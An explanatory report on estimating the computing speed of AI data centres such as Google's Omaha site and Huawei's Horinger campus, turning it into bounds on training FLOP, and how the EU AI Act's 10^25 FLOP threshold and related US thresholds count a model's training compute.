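Building 5 has ten times the computing speed of Building 1 with the same power. If the two future buildings had the same average speed per megawatt as the three existing ones, the site would reach only about 332,000 H100e. The other 572,000 in the projection come from the assumption that Google will have much better chips by then.

The latest chip on Epoch AI's list for the site is the TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3 H100e. If Building 3 held only TPUv7s, it would have about 48,000 of them, each with 1.6 kW of IT power. Building 5 would need about 174,000 TPUv7s to reach 401,000 H100e, with only 450 W for each, including its share of servers and network. The projection must therefore rely on later chips. In May 2026 the land for both buildings was still empty. The 904,000 figure depends on Google's future chip designs as much as on its construction,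 so it deserves less confidence than the 199,000.

An analyst who guessed the wrong generation for an existing building could easily be off by a factor of two. The step from Building 2 to Building 3 is a factor of 2.3. By comparison, Epoch AI expects most of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4.

### Horinger: more power for less computing

US export controls have kept Huawei's chips slower and less efficient than Nvidia's, so a Chinese site with Huawei chips has less computing speed than a Nvidia site with the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

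*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI arrived at the figure. Epoch estimated the buildings' power from their cooling equipment and inferred the chips from Huawei's sales over time, with a four-month lag. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a nearly fourfold range.

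As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with the total supply of chips. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, of which Horinger would have used 11%. The estimate is therefore possible, but the check is weak evidence for it, because a site with twice as many chips would also have passed and because Cottier and Bye had already used the sales data to identify the chip type.

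Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing speed, because it has 5.6 times the power and 2.5 times the computing speed per megawatt. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found the same ratio in an earlier hardware comparison. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs uses 4.1 times the power of a GB200 NVL72, and 2.5 times the power per FLOP. The agreement gives some support to the assumed specifications, though neither ratio was measured at a working site. Computing speed per megawatt can also differ between sites that use the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists another campus in Inner Mongolia that probably uses 910Cs, at about 560 H100e per megawatt, or 17% more than Horinger.

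Empty racks complicate the estimate further. The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for four buildings at Horinger, one of which hasn't opened yet. The catalogue lists 216 MW for the same four. The lower figure is almost exactly 76% of the higher one, which matches the reported rack occupancy that Epoch AI applies to the whole campus. The lower figure is sensible for estimating what is there now, but the higher one is better for estimating what the buildings could hold.

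Newer chips don't always give more H100e per megawatt either. Epoch AI expects a sixth building in 2028 to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt. For this estimate, it started from a report that the building can hold 100,000 accelerator cards, assumed they would be Ascend 950DTs, and multiplied by the occupancy rate. The 950DT has a lower peak 8-bit rate than the 910C, though the two rates are for different kinds of 8-bit number.

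### Starting from a known inventory

If the owner has announced how many chips a site has and of what type, the analyst can run the calculation in the other direction:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The peak rate is the number of chips multiplied by the data-sheet rate per chip, so it no longer depends on power. For the 200,000 chips at Colossus, this gives 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the figure Pilz and colleagues list, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI accordingly lists Colossus at 200,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) from February 2025 in its record of the largest sites.

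Estimating computing speed from a chip inventory is more reliable than estimating it from power, because the analyst needs only the chip count and a published specification. When the analyst starts from power, any error in the cooling estimate, overheads or chip type carries through to the computing speed. Epoch AI also trusts IT power calculated from chips more than IT power calculated from cooling equipment, although it can seldom get the necessary chip counts.

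The power figure is probably still too high. At rated power, Colossus needs 291 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's method. If its servers averaged 7.8 kW, like the busiest ones Newkirk and colleagues measured, it would need about 222 MW.

Pilz and colleagues compared their power estimates with figures reported by some owners and found a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker support than it looks, because correlation measures only whether larger estimates go with larger reported figures. It would be the same if every estimate were 30% too high. Some of the reported figures were probably for IT equipment and others for the whole facility, which would hide an error of that size.

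An inventory based on a company's announcement can also be wrong. The company may have announced chips it has ordered but not installed, and even an accurate announcement can be misread.

### Misreading the specifications

The most common mistake is to use a peak rate that assumes sparsity, which doubles the result. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Nvidia's H200 at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and its B300 at 10 × 10^15, both about double the rates without sparsity. The article lists Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in 2027, at 2 × 10^15 and concludes that it will be half as fast as the H200. If Huawei's figure doesn't assume sparsity, the two chips have about the same peak rate without it.

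Nvidia's product names can cause another doubling error. A GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two B200 GPUs with an ordinary processor. The GB200 NVL72 server has 36 superchips, so it has 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, or about 125,000 H100e. Counting them as superchips would give 250,000 H100e. Press reports in August 2024 that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s have the same ambiguity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids it by stating that it counts each NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs.

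Precision is harder to account for because the right figure depends on how the developer trains. Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit rates. They were unsure when 8-bit training had become widespread, since developers rarely report their precision, and they noted that 8-bit figures would make machines from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice.

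Some chips reach their 8-bit rate only with integers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, so developers convert models to 8-bit integers to run them on it. H100e figures don't distinguish between the two formats, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which follows Epoch AI's method, uses either one.

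At Horinger, using 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers barely changes the H100e count but roughly halves the usable rate. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 384-chip system at 300 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or about 0.78 × 10^15 for each 910C. That is 0.79 of an H100's 16-bit rate, close to the 0.76 that Epoch AI uses at 8 bits. The catalogue lists the site's peak rate as 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, but its 105,000 910Cs could reach only about 0.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Which figure applies depends on the number format developers use when training on these chips, and there is little public evidence about that. Among the notable AI developers that Hugging Face examined, only Zhipu AI had disclosed in its training documents that it used Ascend chips.

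## How does computing speed become an upper bound on training FLOP?

A chip with a peak rate of H FLOP/s can perform at most H operations in a second. If it spends a share U of that rate on useful training work, it performs L × H × U useful operations in L seconds, and N such chips perform N times as many:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as one of two ways for developers to estimate their own training compute. In one worked example, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The example doesn't give N and L separately, because only their product, the chip-hours, affects the result.

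A developer can read all four quantities from its own logs, but an outsider with a catalogue has only N × H, the site's peak rate. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI puts that rate at 3.93 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. The outsider has to get the duration and utilisation from other sources.

### Choosing a period

Power limits how fast a site can compute but not how long it runs, so the analyst must state a period when giving an upper bound on total operations. At its full peak rate, Omaha could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in a day, 3.1 × 10^27 in 90 days and 1.2 × 10^28 in a year. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, needed no period for computing clusters because it set their reporting threshold as a rate, 10^20 FLOP/s.

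Ninety days is a reasonable duration to assume for a typical large training run, and a year is a generous maximum for a single run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts most state-of-the-art runs at two to four months and describes runs of more than a year as unlikely. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, found that many runs now exceed 100 days. Durations had been growing by 26% to 50% a year, but Epoch AI expects growth of only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, because developers in a fast-moving field don't want to wait long for results.

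If the number of working chips changes during the period, the European Commission tells developers to apply the formula separately to each stretch with a constant number of chips and add the results. This applies to Omaha, where the opening of the third building, probably around 30 June 2026, raised the site's capacity from 88,000 to 199,000 H100e. A 90-day run that began on 16 May would have had 88,000 H100e for the first 45 days and 199,000 for the rest. Using 199,000 for all 90 days would overstate the run's total FLOP by 39%.

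### Utilisation

Developers usually report utilisation as model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = tokens processed per second × FLOP per token ÷ combined peak rate of the chips

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, when it processes the text. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so the Commission's other method of estimating training compute is to calculate 6 × parameters × tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only these active parameters count.

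The factor of six omits some of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text, but this seldom matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

Erben and colleagues give a utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large distributed runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives developers a target of more than 40%. The 40% used in the calculations below is therefore a fair central assumption for a well-tuned run, but some recent figures are far lower.

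According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reached 21% utilisation in steady operation during the first training stage of its Beam model and averaged 18% over all the steps it executed, measured against the chips' 16-bit peak. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in this stage, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who knew the exact number of chip-hours but assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

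NVIDIA's *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that training jobs on a collection of the company's large clusters averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, when 35% to 50% counts as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their MFU. An average over many users' jobs is a poor guide to one carefully prepared frontier run, but a better guide to what a whole site achieves over a quarter.

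Much of the loss comes from chips waiting for data or for one another, and these delays grow as a developer spreads a model over more chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead at 10% to 15% with 64 chips, and the idle time at 15% to 25% when a developer splits a model into four stages that work in sequence. The data-sheet peak also assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed, but chips constantly slow down to stay within their power and heat limits.

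The reported figures can also be wrong. One job that Pedersen and colleagues examined, which ran on 288 chips, had a reported MFU of 54% and looked like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but counters on the chips showed 26%. The software had used a formula for the FLOP per token that didn't fit the model's design.

Utilisation is even harder to guess for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Reflection trained Beam this way for four weeks on 10,500 GB300 chips, which could have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations at their 16-bit peak, nearly 20 times the total for the first stage. But some of the chips in such a run generate the attempts while others adjust the model, and a published utilisation figure may cover only the second group. *ThunderSync* (2026), for example, leaves out both the arithmetic and the capacity of the chips that generate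 attempts, although any time the other chips spend waiting for them lowers its figure. Applying 40% to all 10,500 chips would therefore be little better than a guess.

### Operations performed and operations needed

Chips often do more arithmetic than the model requires. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers can instead discard them and recompute them when needed. NVIDIA's *Activation Recompute* describes a selective setting, which recomputes chosen parts of a layer, and a full setting, which recomputes entire layers and requires the most computation.

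If a developer recomputes every layer, each token in effect goes through the forward pass twice. That takes 8 operations per parameter (2 + 2 + 4) instead of 6, or a third more. A developer who correctly declares 10^25 FLOP may therefore have run about 1.33 × 10^25 on the chips.

Padding adds a little more, because chips multiply large tables of numbers in blocks of a fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average overhead of 2% to 3% for large tables with convenient dimensions, and up to 12% for those with awkward dimensions. Full recomputation and the worst padding together would bring the total close to 1.5 × 10^25, though few runs are likely to have both.

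The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving recomputation out because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The European Commission and MFU also leave it out. A run with full recomputation and an MFU of 40% runs its chips at about 53% of their peak rate. Putting the 53% from the chips' counters into the formula would overstate the training compute by a third. Full recomputation also caps the MFU at 75%, since the chips spend at least a quarter of their operations on repeated work.

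### Omaha over 90 days

With 40% utilisation and 90 days, which is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, the formula gives for Omaha:

C = 3.93 × 10^20 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 120 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. The site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 hours.

If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, and if Google's chips, like the H100, run half as fast at that precision, the total falls to 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the time to reach 10^25 rises to 35 hours. The total is still well above the 10^25 line, but for a much smaller site the choice of peak rate could decide the answer. Erben and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak rate. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP with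 16-bit numbers, which is below the line, and 1.3 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers, which is above it.

### The smallest H100 site that reaches the line

Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips needed for a given total:

N = C ÷ (L × H × U)

Training with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers takes 10^25 ÷ (7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40), or about 3,250 H100s. At 1,450 W each, including their share of the servers and network, these chips need 4.7 MW of IT power. The facility would need 5.7 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2 and 6.6 MW with 1.4. Epoch AI's database of models uses smaller overheads, with a PUE of 1.08 and no allowance for the network between servers, so its method would give 4.5 MW.

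Omaha has 50 times as much IT power as this minimum. Epoch AI acknowledges that its catalogue misses many sites below 100 MW, and a site with 100 MW of IT power could hold 21 clusters of this size.

The minimum depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 800 H100s, while one with Beam's 18% utilisation would need 7,200 to finish in 90 days. Newer chips need less power for the same work. About 1,300 of Nvidia's B200s could replace 3,250 H100s, and would draw about 2.5 MW in 18 racks like those at Microsoft's Fairwater sites.

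### Starting from a meter reading

An analyst who knows how much electricity a run used doesn't have to assume either the site's capacity or the run's duration. Energy is average power multiplied by time. If E is the energy and P is the average facility power per chip, then E ÷ P is the number of chip-hours, or N × L. The formula becomes:

C = (E ÷ P) × H × U

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. In the measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, H100 servers training language models averaged about 7.7 kW, or 0.96 kW per chip. With Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for the rest of the IT equipment and an average PUE of 1.4, P is 1.54 kW per chip. The run therefore uses about 11 GWh, however long it lasts. With Google's PUE of 1.09, it would use about 8 GWh.

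P should be the power the chips actually draw. At rated power, the same run would appear to need 14 GWh. An analyst who divided a meter reading of 11 GWh by the rated power would infer too few chip-hours and a total of about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, wrongly placing the run below the threshold.

The reading also doesn't show utilisation, because a chip waiting for memory still draws considerable power while doing little arithmetic. For this reason, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) studies the link between MFU and power only for workloads limited by arithmetic speed; elsewhere, the relationship is not expected to be linear. The meter must also cover only the machines used for training, since a reading for a whole site includes every other job that ran there.

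Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use energy consumption to check the training compute a developer declares. This seems a good use for the method, since a regulator can ask the developer which chips it used and for how long, while most outsiders can't even get the meter reading.

### Is the result an upper bound?

The 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for Omaha is a central estimate of what one long run could achieve with all the site's chips, not an upper bound. A developer who achieved 50% utilisation instead of 40%, or trained for 120 days, would exceed it. The estimate would be an upper bound only if every factor multiplied to produce it were at its maximum.

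Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could estimate a cloud customer's computing budget by multiplying the combined peak rate of the customer's chips by the available time and an "assumed average utilisation". They say the result is only an upper bound on the size of a training run, which is a little imprecise. It usually is an upper bound, because customers also use their chips for other things, but a customer who devoted all its chips to one run and achieved higher utilisation than the assumed average would exceed it.

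For an upper bound, each factor has to be set at its ceiling. Utilisation can be set to 100%, which allows for any amount of recomputation because chips can't exceed their peak rate whatever they are computing. The peak rate has to be the one for the lowest precision at which someone could train. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which measures training with 4-bit numbers, notes that utilisation can exceed 100% when the developer divides the achieved rate by the 16-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is also too low for a chip that runs faster with 4-bit numbers.

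The number of chips has no firm ceiling either. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for IT power covers 80% of cases, and an owner who plans for measured instead of rated power can fit about 16% more H100s into the same megawatts. The catalogue therefore supports only a conditional limit for Omaha. If the peak rate is right and the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, the site can contribute at most 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP to a model in 90 days. The model's total could be higher if the developer also trained it elsewhere.

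True ceilings are often too high to be useful. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that a site with H100s could not have reached 10^25 FLOP within a year. At 100% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 160 chips in 20 servers would be enough, instead of 800 chips. No real run would come close to that efficiency, but the analyst has to allow for it.

This matters most for inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre's operator accounts for what its chips have done and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. At Omaha's full 8-bit peak rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven hours. Over 90 days, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's chip-hours to rule out a run of that size.

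To show instead that a site could reach the line, an analyst needs to use cautiously low values rather than ceilings. A cautious estimate for Omaha might assume a 60-day run with 16-bit numbers and 20% utilisation. Even if the true IT power is also lower than the estimate by a factor of 1.4, and the chips are half as fast as Epoch AI assumes, the total is still 7 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times the line.

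### How much each assumption matters

The table starts from 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for Omaha, which is 12 in the units of the last column, and changes one assumption at a time. The choices define the run the analyst has in mind. The errors concern facts the analyst doesn't know exactly, either about the site or about how well such runs usually go.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | Total (10^26 FLOP) | Type |
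|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 90 days | 60 or 120 days | 8.1 or 16 | Choice |
| Period | 90 days | 1 year | 50 | Choice |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit | 6.1 | Choice |
| Share of the site's chips in the run | All | Half | 6.1 | Choice |
| Operations counted | Those the model needs | Full recomputation as well | 16 | Choice |
| IT power | 237 MW | 169 or 332 MW | 8.7 or 17 | Error |
| Speed of the chips per megawatt | Epoch AI's estimate | Half or double | 6.1 or 24 | Error |
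| Utilisation | 40% | 20% or 60% | 6.1 or 18 | Error |
| Opening of Building 3 | Before the run | Halfway through the run | 8.8 | Error |

It makes little sense to average over the choices. Nobody knows the probability that a hypothetical run lasts 60 days and not 120, so the analyst should state the period and, if necessary, give results for several. The errors can be combined, provided that they are roughly independent. Because the formula multiplies its factors, the errors multiply too, and their logarithms add. If each quantity is probably within a factor f of its central value, the combined factor F is given by:

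(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²

For Omaha, f is 1.4 for IT power and 2 for chip speed. For utilisation it is 1.73, because the range of 20% to 60% is within that factor of 35%, its midpoint on a log scale. The combined factor is about 2.6, which is less than the product of the three, 4.8, because the errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction. At 35% utilisation, the total for 90 days with 8-bit numbers is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, with a range from about 4 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^27.

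Only the first of these factors has a measured 80% range. The other two have plausible ranges that are treated as 80% ranges, so the combined range is approximate. As a rough check, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's Horinger site extends about a factor of 2 either side of the middle. For Omaha, IT power and chip speed alone give a factor of 2.2 at a nominal 80%, so the range here may be somewhat too wide.

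If the analyst learned exactly how much IT power Omaha has, the combined factor would fall only from 2.6 to 2.4. Learning which chips are inside would reduce the factor to 1.9. A reliable report about the hardware would therefore improve the estimate much more than better satellite images would.

Even a factor of 1.9 is large compared with the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows developers, and it applies only to a training run that the analyst has defined in advance. The uncertainty is much larger for a real model whose training nobody has described. In its database of models, Epoch AI labels an estimate "speculative" if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for the training time and hardware, and gives it a 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. Its example is GPT-4, for which there were at least secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. For Omaha, Epoch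 AI has only a speculative guess that Google DeepMind uses the site.

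## What does the 10^25 FLOP line in the EU AI Act count?

The line counts the cumulative computation used to train a general-purpose model. Once that exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses this presumption because capabilities are hard to measure. Article 51 classes a model with high-impact capabilities as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". A model also belongs to this class if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

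The Act applies this line to a model's total compute, not to a data centre. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. If OpenAI trained such a model at Stargate Abilene and sold access to it in the EU, OpenAI would be the provider. Oracle would not become one by owning the chips, nor Crusoe by developing the site. The location of the chips doesn't matter either. Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are established. The rules affect data centres only indirectly, through the providers' duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the computing resources and energy they used, and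 providers of systemic-risk models must also protect the model's physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The model also has to be general-purpose. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one narrow task is outside the definition. One of the Commission's examples is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Because that model is excluded for its narrow abilities, a weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be excluded too.

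### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that its model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data. The notification can therefore come before the model exists. In it, the provider gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at that figure. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still keep count, because the Commission regards any later development by the provider as part of the same model's life. Further training can therefore take the total over the threshold after release.

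In its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and doesn't belong in the class, for example because its benchmark scores are well below those of the best models. The provider must prove this and can't rely on safety measures, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission decides, and end only if it accepts the argument.

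Rebuttal should become easier over time for models just above 10^25 FLOP, because the threshold is fixed while the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. The Commission says it will take into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. In late 2026, the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may well have a good case, but rebuttal would be much harder for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4.

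The Commission can also place a model below the line in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Its criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. So proof that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train would not rule out that the systemic-risk rules apply to it.

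Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What goes into the total

An annex to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains what belongs in the "cumulative" computation, which Article 51 doesn't spell out. The general rule is to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

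| Computation | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Includes anything that directly updates the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public | Yes | Includes samples that the developer discards |
| Training behind merged or reused parameters | Yes | Includes the earlier training of every model that went into the new one |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
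| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No | These only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | These help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output | No | Applies even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model |
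| Training reward models, which score another model's attempts | No | Applies to other auxiliary models too |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Can be a third of the model's own operations |

The rule on discarded samples can decide whether a model crosses the line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then has a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, write 5 trillion tokens of private training data, and keeps the best tenth. Writing needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token:

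2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on the half-trillion tokens that the developer kept adds 3 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.15 × 10^25, above the line. If only the kept samples counted, the total would be 7.9 × 10^24, below the line. The total excludes the computation that trained the larger model, however much it was, because learning from that model's output is a form of distillation. This exclusion fits poorly with the general rule, since a good larger model clearly contributes to what the smaller one can do.

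Merging can also take a model over the line. If a developer averages the parameters of two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25. The rules are less strict for a company that modifies someone else's model, which becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

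Under these rules, a model's legal total can differ from the amount of computing done at a site. A failed experiment uses as many chips and as much electricity as a successful one, but adds nothing to any model's total. Computing used to generate synthetic data in one building counts towards a model trained in another. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. The share that would count under the Commission's rules is probably larger, because some of the rest was used to generate synthetic data, but nobody outside the company knows how much larger.

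The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A model with a given number of parameters and training tokens has the same total whether the developer trains it with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the lower precision only shortens the run. An analyst who uses a catalogue's 8-bit rates therefore doesn't need to adjust the total before comparing it with the Act's threshold, provided that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers.

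### The 30% margin

Providers can estimate their total by any method, including the hardware formula C = N × L × H × U, as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith estimate 9.3 × 10^24, below the line, and not notify the Commission.

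Estimates made from outside have much wider margins. In the table, 1 is the estimate itself.

| Estimate | Where the true value should lie |
|---|---|
| A provider's own total, under the guidelines | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's figure for a site's IT power | 0.71 to 1.4, in 80% of cases |
| Total for a specified 90-day run at Google's Omaha site | 0.38 to 2.6, in roughly 80% of cases |
| A model's total that Epoch AI labels "speculative" | 0.03 to 31, in 90% of cases |

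The uncertainty about power alone is at least as large as the Commission's whole margin, before the analyst assumes anything about chips, duration or utilisation. This hardly matters for a site as large as Omaha, but if a model may have taken either 8 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, only the developer's records can show whether it crossed the line.

### Where the line stands now

The threshold dates from 2023, and pressure to raise it began before the rules took effect. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi,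 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026.

The first major amendment to the Act did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends Article 50 and next amends Article 56, so the text of Article 51, which sets the threshold, is unchanged. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the rules for general-purpose models keep their original timetable.

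The Omnibus also preserves the Commission's power to move the line by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can block a delegated act within three months, or six if it asks for more time. The line was still 10^25 FLOP after the July 2026 amendment, but it could change fairly quickly, so it is worth checking the current text of Article 51(2) before comparing a model with it.

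In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. Only nine of the 33 estimates are "high-precision". Where developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often inferred training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. The law may not cover every model on the list, because Epoch AI didn't check whether each was available in the EU, and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training.

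Raising the line tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would limit the number of models above it only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how much computation the largest training run will use from investment, chip prices and run lengths, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it much as in the past. If existing trends continue, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly as many as were known to exceed 10^25 in mid-2025, and more than 200 would by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from 10 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the aggressive one, but the number grows rapidly in all scenarios. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator would either have to cope with many models or keep raising the line.

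Two US states already use the higher figure of 10^26 operations, in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025. Like the EU's threshold, theirs apply to the total for a model, not to a site. California's law includes later fine-tuning in the total, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

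### Lines that do apply to hardware

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds for both models and computing clusters. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report its location and total computing power if it was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second.

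A cluster exactly on that line, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation it would need 29 days. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours at its maximum, or 2.9 days at 40% utilisation. The order's two lines were not equivalent, because a cluster with only 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about a third of the reporting line for clusters, could reach 10^26 operations in a 90-day run at 40% utilisation.

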